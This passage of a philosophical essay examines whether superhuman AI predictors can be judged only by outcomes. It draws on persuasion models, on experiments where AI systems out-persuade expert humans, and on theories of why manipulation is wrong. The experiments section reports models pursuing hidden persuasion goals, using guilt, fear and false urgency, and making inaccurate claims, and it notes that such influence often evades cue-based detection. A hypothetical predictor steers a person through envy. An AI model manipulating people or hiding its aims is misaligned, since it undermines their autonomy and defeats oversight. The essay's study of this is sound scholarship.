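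If the judge can only be lenient or strict, the prosecutor needs to ask the simulated judge just one question, which is whether she would convict if she were 60% sure of guilt. From the answer he learns which type the real judge is, and his conviction rate rises from 40% to 50%. If there were 1,000 levels of strictness, he could find the right one with ten questions by halving the remaining range each time. Harris and colleagues show that a more precise picture of the receiver gives the sender a higher expected payoff. But simulating a rational receiver only lets the sender persuade her as far as her rationality allows, and he can't raise that limit.

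In this model, the receiver's knowledge of the simulation makes no difference, because she can already see the sender's policy for informing her and his questions to the simulation reveal nothing more about the facts. Telling a rational judge "I simulated you before choosing my evidence" wouldn't change her verdict. So requiring the sender to disclose such simulations wouldn't protect her, but requiring him to use the same investigation for every judge would.

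Simulating a receiver is more useful to a sender when the receiver is biased, because the sender can learn which errors she makes and choose evidence that exploits them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes training language models to play both sender and receiver with known biases, including correlation neglect and wishful updating. If a predictor could accurately simulate Ana's own errors, we could infer little about how far it could steer her from the limit that protects a rational person.

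### A defence lawyer with the same powers

In every version so far, only one person chooses the receiver's evidence. Now suppose a defence lawyer can also order any investigation, and wants an acquittal as much as the prosecutor wants a conviction. If the judge were about to convict on a 50% belief in the defendant's guilt, the defence would order another test, because a result that lowered the belief even slightly would lead to an acquittal. If the judge were about to acquit on a 20% belief, the prosecutor would order a test that sometimes raised it to 50%. One side or the other can gain from another test until the judge is certain.

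Kamenica describes a general method for finding such outcomes, from his work with Gentzkow. Applied to these two lawyers, it implies that the judge learns the whole truth and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty, and no one else. She gets this result without becoming any cleverer, because the prosecutor faces an opponent who is equally good at producing evidence and wants the opposite verdict.

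The method works reliably only if each side can produce any evidence it likes. Otherwise, competition doesn't always reveal more. The two sides must also have opposed aims. If the predictor that advises Ana to go abroad and the one that checks its advice both belong to the recruiting company, the second may have no reason to order the extra test.

### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

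The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a sender who has "the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". They use "manipulating" as an everyday word without defending a definition, and philosophical accounts differ on whether this case counts as manipulation.

On most target-centred accounts, the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge. The judge notices everything relevant in the evidence and gives it exactly the weight it deserves. She makes no mistake, so the case doesn't count as manipulation on Noggle's Mistake Account. Hanna's definition requires that the target's deliberation be made worse, and hers hasn't been. Compared with a judge who has no evidence, she has lost nothing.

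One could object that we should compare the judge's decisions with those she would have made knowing the full truth, which the prosecutor could have found out. He left the evidence incomplete so that she would convict 30 people she would otherwise have acquitted. But by that standard, as with Ana's advisers, anyone who gave less than the best possible help would be at fault. The innocent defendants have the most obvious complaint, and the prosecutor can wrong them without manipulating the judge.

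Influencer-dependent accounts differ on whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. On Klenk's definition he does, because he chose the investigation to get convictions and not to show her reasons. He does reveal some reasons, but only because nothing else would move her, as with Mr Spock and his proofs. On Mills's definition he does not manipulate her, since he presents weak evidence as exactly as weak as it is. Accounts on which manipulation has to be hidden give the same result, because the judge knows his aim and his method. So does Noggle's 1996 account, which would require the prosecutor to be leading the judge away from the belief he thinks right. In this model he knows no more than she does once the result is in, so he too thinks that guilt is 50% likely.

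Gorin asks whether the process of influence tracks the target's reasons, and the prosecutor's does to some extent. His investigation is 7/3 times as likely to return "guilty" if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, whereas the searching predictor's influence on Ana didn't depend on whether the job suited her. The prosecutor would like his influence not to depend on the truth either, but a rational judge who knew his policy would then ignore the result.

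The claim that the prosecutor manipulates judges is harder to dismiss when he can recognise the lenient ones. He then gives them evidence that makes them right 70% of the time instead of 90%, only because he knows they will settle for it. Someone who doesn't mind him choosing the same investigation for every judge might well mind this. Still, a lenient judge's willingness to convict when guilt is 50% likely isn't a fault in her reasoning, and she knows how good her evidence is.

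Ordinary selling can have the same structure. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't right for them. This makes him more credible to the others, and ideally for him, they end up just convinced enough to buy. Few people would call his frankness manipulative, though it might count as manipulation under Klenk's definition, since he is frank only to sell cars.

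Dughmi and Xu give an example in which the sender has the opposite kind of motive. A financial adviser cares about long-term returns, but her client looks only at short-term ones. If she tells him everything about two stocks, or nothing, the expected long-term return is 1/3. She can raise it to 5/9 by recommending a stock without revealing all she knows, and he is right to follow her recommendation even by his own short-term standards. Under target-centred accounts, she is not manipulating him, for the same reason that the prosecutor is not a manipulator. Under Klenk's definition, she is manipulating him if she chose the recommendations only for their effect.

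None of these disagreements depends on the influencer being cleverer than the target. The judge reasons perfectly, and the prosecutor may reason no better than she does. He only controls what she learns. Philosophers would still disagree about whether he manipulates her, because they disagree about whether his aim matters when her reasoning is sound, and making him more capable would not settle that.

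## What experiments on AI persuasion show about the loss of parity

The prosecutor and the judge may be equally clever, whereas premise 4 of the parity argument concerns an influencer far more capable than its target. How much that premise matters in practice depends partly on how close existing AI systems are to being superhuman predictors. Researchers have run several large experiments on how much better AI is than humans at changing people's minds and where its advantage comes from.

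### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

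The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The fundraisers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary workers, the best persuader won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
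|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

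Forty-three of the debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of this, their persuasive effect had risen by about one point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

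Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 462*, quotes a broader conclusion from the paper's first version, that AI is a more capable "conversational persuader" than the best-prepared experts the team could recruit. The current version limits the claim to text and to the experts the team tested. The persuaders were all strangers to the participants, so a friend or a family doctor might do better.

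### Volume in place of prediction

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

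The slowed AI kept all its knowledge and its understanding of people. If it had been much better than the debaters at judging what would persuade a particular person, it should have won even with short messages. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the AI was instructed to provide information and not to work out each person's weak spots. The researchers also limited length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

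Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the third reason is right, an influencer can send many claims instead of predicting which one will work. Suppose one claim in 50 would change Ana's mind. An influencer that picks claims blindly has about a 22% chance of including one that works if it sends 12 claims, and about a 53% chance if it sends 37. An influencer that could predict which claims would work would need to send only one of them.

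*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also points to volume. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing from the target's own values) and deep canvassing (listening to her and drawing out her experiences) depend more on understanding the other person, and both did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

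But a strategy that changes people's opinions may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Providing facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting signatures. Across strategies and models, they found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. So an influencer that could predict exactly what Ana would think of a job abroad might still be wrong about whether she would take it.

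### Claims that nobody has time to check

Giving reasons is a mark of rational persuasion, and these AI systems gave many. But 37 claims in 14 minutes gives the target about 23 seconds per claim, less any time she spends writing replies, so she has little chance to assess the evidence for herself.

Participants in the debater and fundraiser experiments were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

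In the 2025 study, the fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence. The errors look like a by-product of saying so much. They don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up didn't increase its effect.

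If an AI can argue equally well for true and false claims, Ana learns nothing from being convinced by it, even if it fails to convince most people. So the protection that parity gives her could disappear well before anyone builds a superhuman predictor. The evidence is still thin, because these are correlations between claims and changes of opinion. In a more direct experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was equally effective at arguing for and against conspiracy theories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists as an open question whether AI is equally good at producing true and false beliefs.

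However, this problem differs from the one in premise 3, because a bystander can count the claims in a transcript and check them at leisure. He would find nothing comparable to check in the single true sentence that the searching predictor sent Ana.

### Whether manipulative tactics explain the effects

If AI persuaded people mainly by manipulative tactics, method markers would still detect most of what it does. Akbulut and colleagues, who define manipulation by its process rather than its success, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro persuades this way.

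In every AI conversation, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy or favour a risky investment. In one version, its instructions were to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, its instructions didn't mention such tactics and prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

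To measure process, the researchers had another language model look for eight cues in the conversations about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making the target doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

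The researchers recorded whether participants changed their opinions, signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus. On public policy, both versions of the model moved people more than the cards did on most measures, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening existing opinions, but not at reversing them. In health, it was the only version that reversed more opinions than the cards did.

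Individual tactics had mixed results too. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for testing many of them. The model may also have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The cues could still identify manipulation without predicting which attempts succeed. Someone who tries a guilt trip and fails has still tried to manipulate his target.

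The public policy result does support Armstrong's worry that forbidding an AI to use certain tactics may do little to limit its influence, since the model had about as much effect with less than a third as many replies containing cues. If each reply without manipulative instructions had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, a bystander would find no cues in 63% of conversations with five replies, although the model had a hidden goal in all of them. If he also asked what the model's goal was and got an honest answer, he would know that it hadn't been open with the participant. The markers can therefore still be used to detect a problem here, provided that someone can check for openness as well as for pressure and trickery.

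The list of cues would also miss the message about Clara, which was true but distracted Ana from her sick father. We can't learn from the experiment how often a model influences people by distracting them with true statements.

### Power and reach

In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that the main danger of persuasive AI is its scale and who controls it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has warned that AI will be far more persuasive than humans. McKenna replies that persuasion is inherently difficult, because people have evolved to look for signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't care about their interests. On this view, AI may never be much better than humans at persuading a given person, but a few powerful actors could use it to dominate the arguments everyone hears.

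The studies that McKenna surveys appeared in 2024 or earlier and mostly found AI to be about as persuasive as humans. The newer results for debaters and fundraisers supersede that finding, at least for text conversations between strangers. Participants' failure to notice false claims also counts against the idea that people are naturally hard to fool, though participants may have been less suspicious in a paid study than they would be when dealing with a salesman.

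Other evidence favours the sceptics. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment's effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

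Persuaders also have to get people to listen. These participants were paid to hold long conversations, and few people would choose to argue with a chatbot about public policy for 15 minutes. An AI that reached 1,000 people and moved each by 13 points would change opinion less in total than a human campaign that reached 10,000 people and moved each by 7 points.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, before the comparison with expert persuaders. It concludes that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments, but that there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or more effective there than human manipulation. It suggests that the results may differ because, outside the laboratory, reaching people can cost more than writing the content, changing one's mind has more serious consequences, and people hear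 competing views. The report leaves open whether the risk will level off or will rise sharply, for example if developers train models on users' reactions or if people come to depend on them.

An AI that sends the same mediocre argument to ten million people may swing an election, but its reach doesn't support the parity argument, because a bystander can judge the message as easily as one printed in a leaflet. Premise 3 is about an influencer that chooses a message because it knows how a particular person will respond.

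### Forecasting one person's response

The 2025 study came closest to testing this kind of selection. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, a chat model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, so the system compared at least 84 replies in total, far fewer than the million messages the searching predictor compared for Ana.

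Even this small search added about 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, and brought a small one up to the level of a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The researchers think a search over more varied replies could do better. Among the open-source models, choosing replies for their predicted effect also raised the share of inaccurate claims by about two percentage points, although nobody had told the system to prefer falsehoods.

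Personalisation had a smaller effect. The team tried several ways of giving models information about a participant, including her initial opinion and her reasons for it, and in some cases her age, gender and politics. On average, this added 0.43 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider evidence as mixed, with gains of about three points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

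None of these experiments tested an influencer that could predict an individual's response to each message well enough to choose what that person would conclude. Average effects can't show whether an AI has that ability. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. In either case, the AI might have been unable to predict how any particular person would react.

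In a more direct test, the AI would write down before each conversation what the participant's final opinion would be if the AI argued for the proposal and if it argued against it. The researchers would then assign it a side at random. The searching predictor's forecasts would nearly always be right, and it would persuade nearly everyone of whichever side it was assigned. By contrast, the AI systems that beat the debaters failed to persuade 52% of the people who started out opposed.

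Such a test could also show that an AI is excellent at predicting people's opinions but has very little influence over them. For example, it might correctly forecast that most people would keep their opinions whatever it wrote. Ana would then have little to fear from it, even though it could predict exactly what she would think.

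## Whether manipulation that benefits its target is wrong

Ana might also have little to fear from a predictor that could get her to do almost anything, if it used this ability only for her good. Suppose her father is well and the job abroad would suit her, but she is about to turn it down because she dreads the move. The predictor forecasts that no fact about the job will change her mind, so it sends her the sentence "Clara starts there on Monday". Ana accepts out of envy, and she thrives.

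Premise 5 of the parity argument is that where people cannot judge the method of an influence, they can judge only its outcomes. If manipulation is wrong only because it harms people, judging outcomes is enough. The benevolent predictor then does no wrong, and anyone who knows how Ana is doing knows everything that matters morally. But if something other than harm makes manipulation wrong, and we can tell whether a superhuman predictor's influence has that feature, premise 5 is false.

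We may be able to tell whether influence that benefits its target is wrong even if we can't agree on whether to call it manipulation. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opposes defining manipulation as wrong the way "murder" is defined as wrongful homicide. He thinks a moral argument should point to objective facts that give us reasons to condemn something. Most explanations of why manipulation is wrong do point to such a fact, for example that the target lost some autonomy or that someone infringed her rights.

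### The friend who lies to keep her safe

Manipulation often harms people. It can help someone dominate a partner, push a customer into an exploitative contract or weaken a democracy. But according to the encyclopedia entry, hardly any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. The standard objection is that manipulation can seem pro tanto wrong even when it benefits its target.

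In the entry's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he tells her, falsely, that her partner has already moved in with someone else. Most people would say he did the right thing on balance. But it would have been better to go over her reasons for leaving, if that would have kept her away just as surely. It is hard to explain why on the harm view, because Tonya is equally safe either way.

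A defender of the harm view could say that we object to Irving's lie out of a sensible habit. Suppose people who manipulate their friends for the friends' own good are right about what is good for the friends 70 times in 100. The friend gains one unit of welfare when they are right and loses three when they are wrong. A hundred such tricks would leave the friends 20 units worse off overall (70 gained and 90 lost). People would be better off with a firm rule against such tricks, and anyone brought up with that rule would feel uneasy even about the 70 that help.

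On this defence, the influencer's ability matters. A predictor that was right 95 times in 100 would gain its targets 80 units, so the rule would only make them worse off. Our unease about the benevolent predictor would then be a habit carried over from living among people who often misjudge what is good for each other.

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of his book on the subject, gives a welfarist reason against manipulation, which has the same weakness, and a Kantian reason, which doesn't. The welfarist reason is that a manipulator replaces the choice of the person affected, who probably knows more about their own life, with the choice of an outsider who probably lacks critical information. The Kantian reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy.

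The welfarist reason depends on Ana knowing better than the influencer what is good for her. A superhuman predictor could be a better judge of that than she is, but it could also predict exactly which sentence will get her onto the plane without being able to predict whether she will be happy when she lands. The Kantian reason doesn't depend on who knows more, so it could still apply even if the predictor were always right about her welfare.

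### Lost autonomy

Irving's lie helps Tonya carry out a decision she made autonomously, yet many people would say the lie is wrong because it interferes with her autonomy, which is roughly her ability to run her own life. Similarly, a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that later gives her more choice of careers and makes her better at reflecting on her own life. If manipulation is wrong only because it reduces autonomy, neither act seems wrong.

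Someone who holds this view could accept that conclusion. Or she could say that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy for an evening but protects it for years. She could then argue that the long-term gain justified the lie, though an honest method would have been better because it would have avoided the short-term loss. That won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to reduce someone's autonomy now even to increase it later.

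The philosopher Sarah Buss makes a more general objection in a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. She argues that when we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive each other, it has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". One of her reasons is that manipulation doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on it, as Irving depends on Tonya deciding to stay away. Her other reason is that autonomous people would not rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting often behave in ways that fit the word "manipulation", and she thinks love may even require it.

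The entry suggests replies to both points. A walker with a false map can choose freely where to go, but he won't get there. Similarly, false beliefs and pressure can leave a person's values and ability to reason intact but make it harder for her to achieve her chosen goals, and we can reasonably count that as a loss of autonomy. As for love, perhaps manipulation that an autonomous person would agree to isn't wrongful.

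If we accept the first reply, the autonomy view supports an objection to the benevolent predictor's message. Suppose Ana wanted to choose her job by what the work was like. The message about Clara made her choose it out of envy, so she had less control over the decision than she wanted, even though it turned out well. This objection doesn't depend on comparing her intelligence with the predictor's. If the predictor had changed her mind with the fact about her work, it would have helped her decide in the way she wanted, and the objection would not apply.

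Buss's point about consent is also less reassuring when the influencer is a superhuman predictor. Someone can accept a certain amount of game-playing from an admirer because she can play too and can lose interest. It doesn't follow that she would accept an adviser that could steer every close decision she makes for ten years. Even if Buss is right that autonomy is the wrong explanation, she doesn't deny that we sometimes have a duty not to manipulate people, so her argument doesn't directly support premise 5.

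### Using someone's agency for one's own ends

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and many philosophers connect manipulation with this idea. The encyclopedia entry warns against following Kant too closely, because he seems to have had a very intellectual picture of rational agency. On that picture, the only acceptable way to influence anyone might be argument that makes no appeal to emotion.

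Renzo's version avoids this. It builds on his point that a manipulator needs his victim to deliberate, because he uses her deliberation for his own ends. When Irving lies to Tonya, his plan depends on her drawing the sensible conclusion that she has nobody to go back to. Renzo regards this use of her deliberation as a special way of using someone as a means.

One objection is that Irving's end is also Tonya's, since she wanted to leave. Renzo replies that someone who manipulates you to make sure you reach your goal does adopt your happiness as his end, but doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your goals. He still imposes on you the end of getting what you are pursuing. That seems right about Tonya. On the evening she is tempted, she has to choose whether to stick to her earlier decision, and Irving makes that choice for her.

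This argument would be less convincing if Tonya had told Irving in January to say anything that would stop her from going back. He would then be pursuing her own goal by a method she chose. A predictor might ask its users for such permission. But if it searched a million possible requests for one that Ana would grant, it would be imposing its end on her when it asked for permission, rather than later.

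On Renzo's explanation, the benevolent predictor clearly wronged Ana, because it decided that she would go abroad and used her own deliberation, distorted by envy, to get her there. Neither her success in the job nor the size of the gap between their abilities changes that.

His explanation may even cover a case that his definition of manipulation leaves out, in which the searching predictor used the fact about Ana's work to get her to accept. The predictor had already decided what she would do and was only looking for a way to bring it about. If manipulating someone is wrong partly because it imposes an end on her, the predictor may have wronged Ana in that way without manipulating her. An auditor with a complete record of the search could find out whether it had imposed an end on her, without knowing how she was doing abroad.

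### Mistakes that leave people better off

On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and he thinks it is bad because mistakes are bad. How this applies to beneficial manipulation depends on why mistakes are bad. If they are bad only because they tend to leave the people who make them worse off, the account becomes a version of the harm view, and Tonya's false belief about her partner was good. If a false belief or a misplaced emotion is bad in itself, Irving's lie was bad to that extent, even though it kept her safe.

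The second reading fits the usual judgment about Irving well. Tonya thinks she should stay away, so going back would also have been a mistake, and Irving induced one mistake to prevent a worse one. A benevolent predictor could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose Ana would make five serious mistakes this year if left alone, and the predictor could prevent all five by getting her to make one small mistake. Doing so would be bad in some respect, but there would be a strong case for doing it anyway.

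But this way of counting treats a mistake that someone else induces in Ana like one she makes by herself. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is doubtful that the badness of a mistake can explain why manipulation often feels like a violation. A friend who misreads a timetable and makes Ana miss her train has also led her into a mistake, but she would hardly feel violated. Cohen has also questioned whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is wrong.

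Even so, on this account, we can judge the predictor without considering outcomes. Ana's rivalry with Clara was a poor reason to move abroad, and Ana made a mistake by giving it so much weight, however happy she is there.

### Gibert and rights against interference

Sophie Gibert's explanation is a particular problem for premise 5, because we can apply it without knowing what manipulation is. According to her Reductive View, when manipulation is wrong, its wrongness is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". These are rights against interference by others, she says in the part of her 2023 paper's abstract that appears on the website Soziopolis. They may or may not rest on our capacity for autonomous action, but they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

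Her main evidence consists of tactics that make the target's reasoning worse and yet, she thinks, aren't even pro tanto wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to her, describes several of them:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for a sweater.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, so that he takes foolish risks.
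- A negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender.

If these tactics are innocent, then bad reasoning isn't what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong.

Parmer defends the view that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that any manipulative act needs a special justification. This can be an exception, which outweighs the wrong, or an exemption, which removes it. He argues that people dispute whether many of the tactics in Gibert's examples are acceptable. Where they are, as perhaps in basketball, the reason may be that they follow the conventions of a competitive activity, which gives people pleasure and other shared goods. Gibert also says that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for manipulating him. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is certainly wrong by default.

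In another case, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert accepts that Molly wrongs Tom, and suggests that she violates his right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. He also finds it hard to see how such a theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them. The encyclopedia entry similarly objects that Gibert has to show that every clearly wrongful case violates some right, and that we have independent reason to believe in that right. The entry also cites a critical discussion by Renzo.

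Renzo's own explanation suggests a stronger objection. If manipulation always involves turning a person's agency against her for someone else's ends, people may have a right against manipulation itself, in which case we wouldn't need another right to explain what Molly did to Tom.

But if Gibert is right, premise 5 is false even if the rest of the parity argument succeeds. Suppose nobody can say whether the benevolent predictor manipulated Ana. We could still ask whether it was entitled to influence her choice of job. If she had hired it only to book her flights, it would have interfered in a decision she hadn't invited it into, and she could object to that even though she loves the job. If she had hired it as a coach and told it to push her out of her comfort zone, her objection would be much weaker.

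Gibert's view covers only influence that works in some way other than giving the target additional reasons, so it doesn't imply that the predictor's use of the true fact about Ana's work was wrong. It also doesn't establish whether Ana has a right that no single adviser settle 100 of her close decisions, because that would take a theory of rights, which Gibert doesn't offer. The question would be just as open if the adviser were an exceptionally shrewd aunt instead of a predictor.

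### Cohen's defence of everyday manipulation

In the forthcoming article *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also denies that manipulation is fundamentally bad, because it serves as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire.

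Cohen gives a small example in the account of an ordinary morning that opens his book. You are running late for a meeting with a colleague who easily feels disrespected, so you text her a somewhat more dramatic reason for the delay than the real one. This spares her a slight you never intended, and the meeting goes better. It would be strange to call this a serious wrong that happens to have good consequences.

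Cohen uses "manipulation" broadly, and Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even with a neutral definition, we would still have to ask why the wrongful instances are wrong. Cohen would have to answer by looking at the features of each case. For the benevolent predictor, we would ask whether it deceived Ana, exploited her or disregarded her autonomy. None of these questions is about how well she is doing, so Cohen's view doesn't support premise 5 either.

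It is also unclear how much of his defence carries over to predictors. Cohen bases it on manipulation's role in a good human life, and he thinks we need an account of human nature to decide whether something is morally good or bad. The colleague who receives your dramatic text will probably send someone a similar one next week. People constantly smooth things over for each other this way, though each person can do it only now and then, with uncertain success. A predictor that did it to everyone, all day, without ever needing it done in return, might not be part of the same practice.

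### Two sets of preferences

If all these explanations are mistaken and only the effect on Ana's welfare matters, we would have to judge the predictor's influence by whether it made her better off. As we saw with Armstrong's billionaire, this can be hard to determine when a person's values are vague. It can also be hard when her values are clear but the influence changes them.

In a hypothetical case, Ana cares most about her friends and Sunday lunch with her family, and sees work as a way to pay the rent. If she moved abroad, she would come to care most about her work within two years. The table scores staying and moving out of ten, both by her current preferences and by those she would have after moving.

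| | By her present preferences | By the preferences she would acquire abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 6 | 3 |
| Leaving | 4 | 8 |

Ana's present preferences favor staying, but the preferences she would acquire by leaving favor leaving. Waiting to see how she feels doesn't help, because her preferences will match whichever choice she makes, and she will be glad she made it. A company could send 500 clients like Ana abroad and keep another 500 at home, entirely for its own convenience, and a survey two years later could find all 1,000 of them content with the choice.

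Ana would end up at 8 instead of 6 if she left, but this shows that leaving is better only if the two scales measure the same thing, and she may simply become someone who gives higher marks. Choosing by score also favours any change that makes a person easy to please, so a predictor could bring her to 10 by getting her to want nothing except an armchair and a television.

Another option is to count both sets of preferences. If her present preferences get weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and the later ones get the rest, the scores are

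Staying: 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 3*w*

Leaving: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 5/7, or about 71%. She should leave if the weight is lower than that and stay if it is higher. No fact about Ana obviously tells us which weight to use. Fixing the weight doesn't settle the matter either if we are unsure about the scales. With a weight of 60%, leaving wins by 5.6 to 4.8. But if she would score twice as generously after the move, we should halve the later scores to 1.5 and 4, and then staying wins by 4.2 to 4.

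People face this problem even without a predictor when they decide whether to emigrate or have a child. But the predictor can also control which preferences Ana ends up with. It could spend a year making her care about her career while she is still at home, so that her life there falls from 6 to 3 by her new preferences. Or it could keep her homesick abroad, so that leaving scores 4 instead of 8. Judging its influence by the preferences she ends up with therefore lets the predictor choose the standard.

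We could avoid this by always judging the outcome by the preferences she had before the predictor first wrote to her. But then we would also have to say that a music teacher had done a pupil no good by giving her a love of Bach that she never wanted, if the lessons took time she would rather have spent playing football. To count the teacher's influence as a benefit but not the predictor's, we would have to judge the methods each used to change the person's preferences, which outcome-based evaluation was supposed to make unnecessary.

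### What counts as Ana's welfare

The difficulty with Ana's scores arises on a preference theory of welfare, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The two main alternatives are hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and objective-list theories, on which things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them.

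A hedonist would ignore the scores and ask how much Ana would enjoy each life. If she would have more pleasure abroad, the predictor benefited her by getting her to go, whatever she wanted before or after. This gives a definite answer if we can compare the pleasure of a Sunday lunch with that of finishing a difficult project. But the predictor can change what she enjoys as well as what she wants. If it got her to take intense pleasure in the armchair and the television, the hedonist would have to call that a benefit too, as long as the pleasure lasted.

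Preference theorists often try to choose between conflicting preferences by asking what a person would want if she were fully informed. This helps if Ana misjudges what life abroad would be like. It doesn't help if she would still put her family first after learning everything about both lives, but would put her work first if she learned the same facts after two years abroad. Her fully informed preferences would then conflict too.

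On an objective-list theory, the predictor can't change the standard by changing Ana. It may still be unclear which life is better, since staying gives her more friendship and leaving gives her more achievement, and nobody knows how much achievement makes up for a given loss of friendship. But if leaving gave her more of everything on the list, leaving would be better whatever she wanted.

Many objective lists also include autonomy, or living by one's own choices. On such a list, how well Ana's life goes depends partly on how she came to leave. Her life abroad would be better for her if her friend had persuaded her with the fact about her work rather than the sentence about Clara, even if everything else were the same. Nobody could then work out how good the outcome was for her without first judging the method. A defender of premise 5 could take autonomy off the list, but would have to explain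 why it doesn't belong there when friendship does.
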